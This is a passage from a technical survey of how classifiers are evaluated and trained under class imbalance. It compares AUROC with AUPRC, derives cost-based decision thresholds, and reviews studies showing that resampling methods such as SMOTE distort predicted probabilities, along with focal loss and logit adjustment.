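- decision trees, and "bagged" trees, which pool the votes of many trees;
- naive Bayes, which treats each measurement as independent evidence;
- nearest-neighbour methods, which label a case by the most similar training cases.

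They repeated the training ten times on each data set, testing on a different tenth of the data each time.

One program dominated on only one of the ten data sets, a set of vehicle outlines. On the other nine, the best program depended on the costs and the class proportions. Very few of the 100 individual runs had a dominant program.

Provost and Fawcett show how to find the best program for given conditions. Two points on a ROC graph have the same expected cost if the line joining them has the slope

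(cost of a false alarm × number of negatives) / (cost of a miss × number of positives).

With five negatives for each positive and equal costs, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 0.2. A steep slope favours points on the left of the graph, where false alarms are few, and a shallow slope favours points higher up and further right. On a data set of road images, naive Bayes was the best choice for slopes below 0.38 and bagged trees for slopes above it. On a set of satellite images, the best choice changed six times among four programs as the slope rose. Comparing programs by accuracy uses only one of these slopes, the ratio of negatives to positives in the test data.

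The study was small, and its selection rule left out the easiest data sets, on which one program might have dominated more often. Some of the curves were also very close together. But the result agreed with an earlier study in which Andrew Bradley compared six programs on six medical data sets. Provost and Fawcett found no dominant program on any of those data sets.

Provost and Fawcett's remedy was to keep more than one classifier. They draw the convex hull of all the ROC curves, which is the tightest outward-bulging boundary around them. A classifier whose curve never touches the hull is not the best under any costs or class proportions, so developers can discard it. The rest go into a hybrid system that switches between them when conditions change. To reach a point on the hull between two classifiers, the system picks one of them at random for each case, with suitable probabilities. They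 prove that the hybrid's expected cost is at least as low as that of any of its members.

Researchers mostly adopted the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) rather than the convex hull. About a decade later, Japkowicz wrote in *Classifier Evaluation* that accuracy was still the most common metric. ROC graphs had not had much success, but AUROC had become fairly popular, especially for imbalanced classes. Provost and Fawcett had already warned that the classifier with the largest area may not be the best for particular conditions. Drummond called the area ineffective when classes are highly skewed and asked colleagues "not to just replace an old orthodoxy with a new one".

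### The precision-recall curve

The last columns of the table above also give the precision-recall curve, which plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal. The curve comes from research on document search, where it matters little how many irrelevant documents were correctly left out. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, say that precision-recall analysis suits tasks in which true negatives add no value.

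Software usually computes the area under this curve, AUPRC, as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive. In the six-case ranking the positives are at ranks 2 and 4, so average precision is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. Average precision is the expected share of positives among the cases read by someone who goes down the list and stops at a randomly chosen positive.

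Average precision depends strongly on the base rate. Random scores get an average precision of about the base rate, so 0.10 is poor on balanced data but very good for a class with one case in a thousand. Suppose a ranking of two positives and four negatives places the first positive after one negative and the second after two. Its average precision is 0.50 and its AUROC is 0.625. If each negative is copied ten times, the positives come after ten and twenty negatives, where precision is 1/11 and 2/22. Average precision falls to 0.09, while AUROC stays at 0.625. The lowest possible average precision also depends on the base rate, at about 0.31 on balanced data and 0.005 at a base rate of 1%.

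Two average precisions are therefore comparable only if the base rates are the same. Flach and Kull propose a rescaled version in which a precision equal to the base rate π becomes 0 and a precision of 1 stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision].

They rescale recall in the same way.

### What Davis and Goadrich proved

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed that on a fixed data set each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other, except where recall is zero. The numbers of positives and negatives are known, so recall and the false positive rate determine the whole confusion matrix. With that exception, recall and precision determine it too.

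One classifier dominates another in ROC space if and only if it dominates in precision-recall space. Two classifiers with the same recall have the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision. The choice of curve therefore matters only when the curves cross, as they did on most of the 1998 data sets.

When curves cross, the two areas can disagree badly. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

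| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Ranking II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Ranking I places more than half of the positives at the very top and ranks the rest poorly. Ranking II puts positives above most negatives, but enough negatives come first to make precision low everywhere. A program trained to maximise AUROC would choose ranking II, so it would not necessarily maximise AUPRC.

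They also found that people often draw precision-recall curves incorrectly, by joining the points with straight lines. A straight line between two points is valid in ROC space, because switching randomly between two classifiers can reach every point on it. In precision-recall space, the path is usually curved. For example, if a classifier finds 5 of 20 positives with 5 false alarms at one threshold, and 10 positives with 30 false alarms at the next, its precision falls from 50% to 25%. Each extra positive adds five false alarms on average, so at 8 positives there are 20 false alarms and precision is 28.6%, whereas the straight line would give 35%.

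Drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve can greatly overstate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which a classifier has perfect precision at 2% recall and the only other known point is where it flags everything. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, but the correct calculation gives 0.031. Average precision avoids the problem because it draws no lines between points.

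### Why rare positives seemed to call for precision-recall

Davis and Goadrich recommended precision-recall curves for highly skewed data because a ROC curve can make a classifier look too good. They compared two cancer-detection programs whose ROC curves were close together and near the ideal corner. Their precision-recall curves showed that one program was clearly better and that there was still much room for improvement.

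The cause is the scale of the horizontal axis. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 cases has a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 15%. If its false positive rate were 1% and its recall stayed the same, its precision would be 48%. On a ROC graph, these two points are only 4% of the horizontal axis apart.

The bioinformaticians Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier developed this argument in 2015. They simulated classifiers on balanced data and on data with ten negatives for each positive. The ROC plots looked the same, but the precision-recall plots were much lower on the imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that readers see high specificity on a ROC plot and wrongly conclude that the alarms are reliable. They recommended precision-recall plots because precision estimates the fraction of future alarms that will be correct.

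Their argument is about what people infer from a plot of one classifier. Many researchers instead took it as a rule that AUPRC is the better metric for choosing between classifiers whenever positives are rare.

### Which mistakes each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rejected that rule. Their Theorem 1 writes both areas in terms of the false positive rate:

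AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)].

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, E is the average over all positives, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and π is the base rate. P(score > t) is the share of all cases that score above t, which McDermott and colleagues call the firing rate.

The first formula holds because the false positive rate at a positive's score is the share of negatives that outrank that positive. The second holds because precision equals 1 − (1 − π) × FPR / firing rate by Bayes' theorem, and averaging precision over the positives gives AUPRC.

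Both formulas hold for the six-case ranking if the threshold case itself counts as flagged. The false positive rates at the two positives are 0.25 and 0.50, which average 0.375, so AUROC is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The firing rates are 2/6 and 4/6, and dividing each false positive rate by its firing rate gives 0.75 both times. Negatives make up 4/6 of the cases, so AUPRC is 1 − (4/6) × 0.75 = 0.50.

The only difference between AUROC and AUPRC that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the firing rate, the share of cases the classifier flags at a given threshold. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few cases, while AUROC counts all false positives equally.

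Theorem 2 applies this to individual mistakes. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative ranked immediately above a positive, and correct it by swapping the two. The ranking N P N P N N contains two mistakes, at ranks 1 and 2 and at ranks 3 and 4.

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original: N P N P N N | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Upper mistake corrected: P N N P N N | 0.75 | 0.75 |
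| Lower mistake corrected: N P P N N N | 0.75 | 0.583 |

Each correction puts one more of the eight pairs in the right order, so each raises AUROC by 1/8. Correcting the upper mistake raises average precision by 0.25, three times as much as correcting the lower one (0.083).

Correcting a mistake raises average precision by the precision at that positive, divided by the number of cases above it and by the total number of positives. Further down the list, more cases lie above and precision usually falls, so corrections there usually add less. McDermott and colleagues state the theorem without exceptions, but a lower correction can add more than a higher one when the list begins with several negatives. In the ranking N N N N P P N P, average precision is 0.303. Correcting the upper mistake raises it to 0.319, and correcting the lower one raises it to 0.321.

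McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the model, and that class imbalance is not the deciding factor. Rarity does, however, affect how strongly AUPRC favours the top of the list. The firing rate is at least π × recall, so at a threshold with 50% recall, the weight of 1 / firing rate is at most 4 on balanced data but can reach 200 at a base rate of 1%.

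### Groups with different base rates

AUPRC's preference for high scores can also affect fairness. If a disease is common in one group of patients and rare in another, a calibrated model gives mostly low scores to the second group, and its mistakes about that group also occur mostly at low scores. According to Theorem 3, as the base rate in one group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only members of the other group. The proof requires perfect calibration in the group with the low base rate.

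McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated data with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they corrected the mistake that most improved the chosen metric at each of 50 steps. In another, they shuffled the ranking at each step, moving each case by up to three positions, and kept the best of 15 shuffles. They ran each experiment on 20 random data sets.

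Optimising AUROC improved the ranking about equally in both groups. Optimising AUPRC improved it much more in the group with the 5% base rate, and in the shuffling experiment the other group's AUROC fell. But the groups had only 200 or 100 members each, so a base rate of 1% means about one or two positives. The shuffles are also a crude substitute for training a real model.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues used four public data sets, on income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and split each by sex and by race. They trained many models, giving the groups different weights, and subtracted each model's AUROC for the group with the lower base rate from its AUROC for the group with the higher one. They tested whether this gap was more closely associated with high overall AUPRC than with high overall AUROC.

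Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where the base rates differed more, a high AUPRC went with a larger gap in favour of the group with the higher rate. Across the data sets and attributes, this effect correlated strongly with the difference in base rates (0.905). McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild, and suggest this may be because the base rates differed much less than in their simulation, where the difference was fivefold. The experiments support a warning about groups with very different base rates, but they don't show that choosing models by AUPRC commonly does serious harm.

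### How the rule spread

McDermott and colleagues also used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. They found 424 papers that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The most common source for this claim was Davis and Goadrich, cited by 144 papers. They preferred precision-recall curves for skewed data but never said that the area under the curve should decide which model is better. A curve lets a reader look at the thresholds that matter, whereas the area averages over all of them, including many that nobody would use.

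Another common argument was that AUROC is misleadingly high when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues answer that a high score does not matter when comparing models, as long as the better model scores higher. This is a good reply for model selection, but it does not help a hospital manager who has a single AUROC of 0.95 and wants to know how many alarms will be false.

### Recent work that still prefers average precision

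Some researchers who work on very rare classes have not accepted the criticism. In *Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery*, Charih, Green and Biggar (2025) call AUROC unsuitable or largely uninformative for predicting which proteins bind to each other. They simulated predictors at class ratios of 1:1, 1:100 and 1:500 and found, like Saito and Rehmsmeier, that the ROC curve did not reflect how much harder the task becomes as the imbalance grows. They recommend recall, precision, F1 and AUPRC.

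Base rates are a particular concern in predicting protein interactions. Estimates of the true ratio of interacting to non-interacting human protein pairs range from about 1:400 to 1:3,400, but developers typically test at 1:10 or 1:100. Charih and colleagues note that some developers correct their precision for the expected base rate. A predictor with 50% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 98% at 1:10, 83% at 1:100, 56% at 1:400, and 13% at 1:3,400. A high AUPRC from a test at 1:10 would therefore mislead as much as a high AUROC, so switching metrics does not help unless the test data also have a realistic base rate.

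*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) uses average precision as its main metric for finding a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms. Of the 66,951 recordings, 142 showed the condition. Altman also reports AUROC, which measures ranking quality regardless of the base rate. Average precision is more demanding when positives are rare, and it is sensitive to the highest-ranked recordings, where Altman expects a screening tool to operate.

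On the final test set, which had 14 positives among 6,713 recordings, the system had an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595. An AUROC of 0.950 means that, on average, 5% of the negatives, or about 335 recordings, rank above a positive. If every positive ranked that low, average precision would be close to zero, so most of the 14 must rank near the top, with a few far below. Those few matter most if the aim is to miss nobody, but average precision barely changes with how far down they are.

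The result is also imprecise, because each of the 14 positives accounts for a fourteenth of the average. Altman also found that choosing the input features once on all the development data, instead of separately within each training round, inflated average precision by 0.11 to 0.13.

### Which uses favour each area

McDermott and colleagues recommend a metric according to the use:

| Use | Recommended area | Reason |
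|---|---|---|
| Comparing models when nobody knows the costs or the setting | AUROC | Every corrected mistake counts the same |
| Early screening, where a missed case is the worst error | AUROC | AUPRC mainly rewards corrections among high scores, which do not prevent misses |
| Sharing scarce help fairly among groups | AUROC | AUPRC can favour the group with the higher base rate |
| Picking a few candidates for expensive tests, or searching documents | AUPRC | False alarms at the top of the list do the most damage |

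The last row covers drug discovery, where chemists can test only the most promising molecules. Charih and colleagues likewise consider precision arguably the most important measure when biologists plan to check predicted interactions in the laboratory. McDermott and colleagues would therefore make the same choice for that use, but because of the consequences of a false alarm, not because interactions are rare.

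The advice on screening is less convincing. As McDermott and colleagues themselves say, a metric should favour corrections among low scores when misses are the worst error. AUROC treats all corrections equally, so it suits screening better than AUPRC does, but still not well.

Their advice to use AUROC when the setting is unknown is also open to question, because developers often know at least the base rate. In Altman's data, 0.21% of recordings are positive, so for half the alarms to be true at 80% recall, the false positive rate must be no higher than about 0.17%. AUROC averages recall equally over all false positive rates, so over 99% of its weight falls outside this usable range.

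### Partial areas and fixed limits

When users can state a limit on the false positive rate, it makes sense to measure performance only within it. Provost and Fawcett describe a user who draws a vertical line at the limit on the ROC graph and picks the classifier with the highest recall there. If the limit is a range, the user can compare classifiers by partial area, the area under the ROC curve between two false positive rates. This area is often divided by the width of the range to give the average recall within it.

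In an example from Provost and Fawcett, two classifiers rank 100 cases, half of them positive. Classifier A puts 20 of the positives at the top, classifier B puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom, and each orders the other 80 cases at random.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average precision, approximately | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Average recall at false positive rates up to 10% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
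| Positives among the first 20 cases, on average | 20 | 12.5 |
| Positives among the first 80 cases, on average | 42.5 | 50 |

The two classifiers have the same AUROC, but A has the higher average precision. Their ROC curves cross where each has flagged 50 cases, so A is the better choice for someone who can examine 20 cases but not for someone who can examine 80. A user whose staff can examine a fixed number of cases can ignore both areas and count the positives among that many of each classifier's top-ranked cases.

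Researchers can compare recall at a fixed false positive rate across data sets with different base rates, but a rate that sounds strict can still be too high for a very rare class. In 2011 the program MP-PIPE scored about 250 million pairs of human proteins, with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.05%. Charih and colleagues report that it predicted 130,470 new interactions. Most of the pairs don't interact, so that rate would produce about 125,000 false positives. If the estimated rate held for the whole set, nearly all of the new predictions were wrong.

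Charih and colleagues suggest comparing predictors by their precision at a fixed recall, such as 50%. One minus this precision is the share of positive predictions that will fail in the laboratory, provided that the test data have the same base rate as the pairs biologists will screen or that the precision is corrected for the difference.

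## Weighting, resampling and moving the threshold, 2001 to 2026

A ROC or precision-recall curve shows how a classifier performs at every threshold, but a bank that screens payments has to choose one threshold. The default of 0.5 often flags no cases when positives are rare, as with most findings of the chest X-ray network. Developers can keep the model and lower the threshold, or they can give rare cases more weight in training or add more of them, so that the model scores such cases above 0.5.

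In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed how changing the training data relates to moving the threshold. He recommended training on the data as they are, then basing each decision on the predicted probability and the costs of error. Many researchers changed the data instead. By November 2026, 34,416 works had cited SMOTE, a 2002 method that creates artificial rare cases, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026).

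### The best threshold for each goal

Suppose a model gives a case a probability p of being positive, and the probability is correct. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice if

p ≥ cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

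Elkan's full formula also allows for the costs of correct decisions. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, which also maximises accuracy. As with Peirce's tornado warnings, if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving an honest payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%. It will therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably honest.

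Balanced accuracy and Youden's J weight each error in inverse proportion to the size of its class, as in the tornado table. If π is the base rate, a case with probability p of being positive should therefore be flagged when p/π ≥ (1 − p)/(1 − π). This simplifies to p ≥ π, so the best threshold is the base rate.

F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case, with probability p of being positive, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) showed that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by differentiating F1.

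Under this rule, a model that has learned nothing and gives every case the base rate as its score maximises F1 by flagging every case. At a base rate of 1%, for example, flagging everything yields an F1 of 0.0198, and each case's score of 0.01 is above half of that, 0.0099. Lipton and colleagues point out that flagging every case may be undesirable when positives are rare.

| Goal | Best threshold on a calibrated probability | Example |
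|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy, Youden's J | the base rate | 0.01 at a base rate of 1% |
| F1 | half the best achievable F1 | 0.20 if the best F1 is 0.40 |
| Expected cost | cost of a false positive / sum of both error costs | 0.09 if a miss costs ten times as much |

If the probabilities are not calibrated, developers can search for the best threshold on validation data, separate from the training and test data. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) did this for 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.859. The search chose an average threshold of 0.42, close to half the F1 (0.43), as expected for calibrated probabilities. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.767, half of which is 0.38, but the search chose 0.12, which suggests that its probabilities for likely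 frauds were too low.

### Weights, copies and synthetic cases

Class weighting multiplies the cross-entropy loss on each rare-class (positive) case by a weight w. A positive case with predicted probability p contributes −w × log(p), and a negative case contributes −log(1 − p). Developers usually set w to the number of negatives per positive, which is 99 at a base rate of 1%.

Consider a group of similar cases, a share q of which are positive. Their average loss is −w × q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p), and it is lowest when

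p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q).

Weighting positives by w multiplies the predicted odds, p/(1 − p), by w. With w = 99, the model predicts p = 0.5 for a group of cases in which 1% are positive, which is the base rate. Weighting by class frequency and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore flags the same cases as ordinary training with the threshold at the base rate. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) likewise notes that, with unlimited data, the weighted loss optimises balanced accuracy.

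Resampling has the same effect by changing the number of cases. Random oversampling copies positives, and random undersampling discards negatives, typically until both classes are the same size. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negatives by t/(1 − t) makes a threshold of 0.5 on the resampled data equivalent to a threshold of t on the original data.

The usual 50:50 balance is therefore right only when the costs have a particular ratio. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, t is 1/11 and the factor is one tenth, so a set of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives should keep 990 negatives. Keeping only 100, to make the classes equal, would be right if a miss cost 99 times as much.

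SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, was a response to the worry that exact copies encourage a model to memorise the few positives. It takes a positive case, picks one of its five nearest positive neighbours at random, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

new case = case + λ × (neighbour − case), with λ drawn between 0 and 1.

For example, if λ is 0.25, a tumour 20 mm in diameter in a patient aged 50 and a neighbouring tumour of 28 mm in a patient aged 58 could produce a synthetic tumour of 22 mm in a patient aged 52.

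### How rebalancing distorts probabilities

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is positive are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the case's features are among positives than among negatives. Random resampling changes only the base rate. Going from 1% to 50% raises the base-rate odds from 1/99 to 1, so all the predicted odds are 99 times too high.

A true risk of 5% has odds of 1/19, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 99 gives 5.21, which is a probability of 5.21/6.21 = 84%.

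| True risk | Risk reported after balancing to 50:50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |

A doctor who trusts the balanced model and treats patients whose predicted risk is 10% or more would treat everyone whose true risk is above 0.11%.

Dividing the reported odds by 99 undoes the distortion. If r is the reported risk, the corrected risk is r / [r + 99(1 − r)], which turns 84% back into 5%. For other class proportions, 99 becomes the odds of the base rate in training divided by the odds of the base rate in use. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, Piccininni and colleagues tested such a correction on simulated data and on a stroke trial. The corrected models generally outperformed the uncorrected ones, which were very poorly calibrated.

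Multiplying all odds by the same number does not change the order of the cases, so it cannot change AUROC or average precision. If rebalancing does improve a ranking, it must be because of how a particular program learns from few positives.

The correction is exact only when sampling does not depend on the features. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of small firms that disappear from the records when they go bankrupt, while surviving small firms remain. Bankruptcy then looks rarer among small firms than it is, and a single factor cannot correct the probabilities for both small and large firms. SMOTE also violates this condition, because its synthetic cases do not in general follow the true distribution of the rare class.

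### Logistic regression in 24 simulated settings

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the damage for logistic regression. They simulated 24 settings, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an event rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each setting they drew 2,000 training sets and fitted models to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They then tested every model on 100,000 new patients.

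Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, the errors were close to those the odds formula predicts.

| Event rate | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercepts after balancing |
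|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Correcting the intercept brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03. But the balanced models ranked patients no better. None of the three methods raised the median AUROC above its value on the original data, and undersampling often lowered it. With 2,500 patients and an event rate of 1%, undersampling keeps only about 50 patients.

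The models trained on the original data had a median recall of 0% at a threshold of 0.5 and an event rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold to the event rate gave a balance of recall and specificity similar to that from resampling.

A case study of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of them malignant, had similar results. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. With a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data found 31% of the cancers with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 0.19, or balancing the data, raised recall to 69–75% and reduced specificity to 74–78%. But the balanced models overestimated the risk so much that, if doctors had acted on predicted risks of 30% or more, the net benefit (true positives minus the weighted harm of false alarms) would have been lower than that of treating nobody.

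The simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula, which logistic regression can fit almost perfectly, so rebalancing had little to improve. Models that fit the data less well might gain more from it.

### Other learning programs and real patients

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulation to six algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. It covered 18 settings, with event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%. On average, no model trained on rebalanced data was better calibrated than the same algorithm trained on the original data, and correcting the intercept did not always fix the calibration.

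At an event rate of 2%, every form of resampling improved ranking, as measured by AUROC, for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. Carriero and colleagues call the gains slight and note that they often came with worse calibration.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients rather than simulations. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain their models, changing only the class balance. The median AUROC fell by 0.002 after oversampling, 0.004 after undersampling and 0.01 after SMOTE. The fall after undersampling was not statistically significant.

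Calibration worsened more. Andersen and colleagues used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In a data set of 45,431 adults, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.83 with or without oversampling, but oversampling raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would score 0.038, which is better than the oversampled model.

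One result favoured resampling. For predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but it lowered the AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only a 50:50 balance and suggest that a milder ratio might distort the probabilities less.

### SMOTE against a tuned threshold

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with doing nothing on 110 data sets and six learning programs. The result depends on the measure:

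| Measure | Share of comparisons in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of recall and specificity | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

SMOTE does well on measures that use a fixed threshold and poorly on measures of ranking, as expected if it mainly moves cases across the threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on the geometric mean by a median of about 0.04. Plain class weights did about as well as SMOTE. SMOTE lowered the median AUROC of TabPFN, a network trained on millions of synthetic tables to label new ones, by 0.017 and its median AUPRC by 0.032.

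György Kovács's 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets gives better evidence for SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the mean AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. Elkan had already noted that the standard way of simplifying decision trees often leaves a single node when one class is rare, so every case gets the same score. The benchmark did not include class weights, tuned thresholds or strong ensembles of trees.

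Tuning the threshold accounts for most of the gain in what looks like the strongest recent case for resampling, Musayev's comparison on 45 tasks. Both remedies helped on average. SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 over the plain models, but a tuned threshold alone accounts for 0.059 of that, and the other 0.017 comes from one type of model. In Musayev's earlier test on the card payments, tuning the threshold did nothing for the random forest, and SMOTE lowered its F1.

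| Model | Gain in F1 from a tuned threshold | Gain from SMOTE and a tuned threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

The neural network's large gain may be due to early stopping. Musayev used scikit-learn's early stopping, which by default ends training when accuracy on held-out cases no longer improves. For a rare class, that can happen before the network has learned to find any positives. Thirty of the 45 tasks used randomly generated data, so it is unclear how often real data would show such a gain.

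Musayev also found that a model's calibration error did not predict how much it would gain from threshold tuning. The F1 rule explains this, since even a perfectly calibrated model needs a threshold well below 0.5 if its best F1 is low. The gain was largest, at 0.120, with 15 to 40 negatives per positive, and fell to 0.045 beyond 100. Musayev suggests that the gain probably falls because the validation data contain too few positives to locate the best threshold.

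Studies that propose new resampling methods rarely compare them with simpler alternatives. Of the 71 experimental papers that Intharah and colleagues examined, one compared its method with plain class weights and three with a moved threshold. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 found their own was the best overall. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) tested more than 40 methods on 57 data sets and found that none was best on all of them.

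Many applied studies also use SMOTE incorrectly. If researchers create synthetic cases before splitting off the test set, some synthetic cases used for training will lie between a training case and a test case, so information about the test set leaks into training. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of applications that 37% make this mistake. They cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting preterm birth, in which near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split first.

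### Focal loss

Object detectors face a more extreme imbalance. A detector may score 100,000 candidate boxes in one photograph, of which only a few contain an object. Most of the background boxes are easy, but together they can dominate the loss. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues at Facebook introduced the focal loss in 2017 to reduce their influence:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × log(p),

where p is the probability given to the correct class, α is a class weight and γ is usually 2. With γ = 0 it is ordinary weighted cross-entropy.

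Suppose a detector gives 100,000 background boxes a 99% probability of being background, and gives 100 boxes with objects only a 10% probability of containing one. With plain cross-entropy, the background boxes contribute a total loss of 1,005 and the missed objects contribute 230. With focal loss at γ = 2 and no class weight, the totals are 0.1 and 187, so training concentrates on the missed objects.

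On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Lin and colleagues raised average precision from 31.1 with the best class-weighted cross-entropy to 34.0 with focal loss, using the same network. The best weights with focal loss were 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background. The rare class got the smaller weight because the factor (1 − p)^γ had already suppressed most of the loss from background.

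Focal loss also distorts probabilities, but differently from class weights. With γ = 2 and equal class weights, the loss is lowest when the model outputs 25% for a true probability of 5%, and 50% for a true probability of 50%. Predictions move towards 50%, but the same cases stay above it, so a developer who wants higher recall still has to set the class weight α or move the threshold.

### Logit adjustment and weights in deep networks

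Networks that choose among many classes have no single threshold to move. They give each class a score, called a logit, and choose the highest. Aditya Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment in 2021, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's base rate from its logit:

adjusted logit of class y = logit of class y − τ × log(base rate of class y),

with τ = 1 as the standard setting. This is the same as dividing each predicted probability by the base rate. If three classes have base rates of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an image has predicted probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the ratios are 0.78, 2.8 and 5. The network then chooses the rarest class. With two classes, the rule amounts to a threshold at the base rate, and so it maximises balanced accuracy.

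Menon and colleagues also built the adjustment into training. The loss adds τ × log(base rate) to each logit before computing the cross-entropy, so the network has to learn larger logits for rare classes to compensate. At test time, the developer uses the logits without this term.

The effect of class weights is less predictable in deep networks than the formula for p suggests. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying some of them by 99 changes little. The weights matter earlier in training. In Ismail's experiments (*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, 2026), networks trained on imbalanced data at first learned only the common class, and later fitted the rare examples in a way that did not carry over to new cases. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* attributes the benefit of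 weights to this early phase, which is why the benefit depends on stopping in time.

The best weight can also differ from the ratio of the class sizes. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines networks in which only the last layer is retrained, for example to tell airplanes (9% of the images) from trucks (91%). The best weight on the rare class depended on the number of images used for retraining. With 20 images, only one or two of them airplanes, the adjusted weight still gave a more balanced classifier, though the results were noisy.

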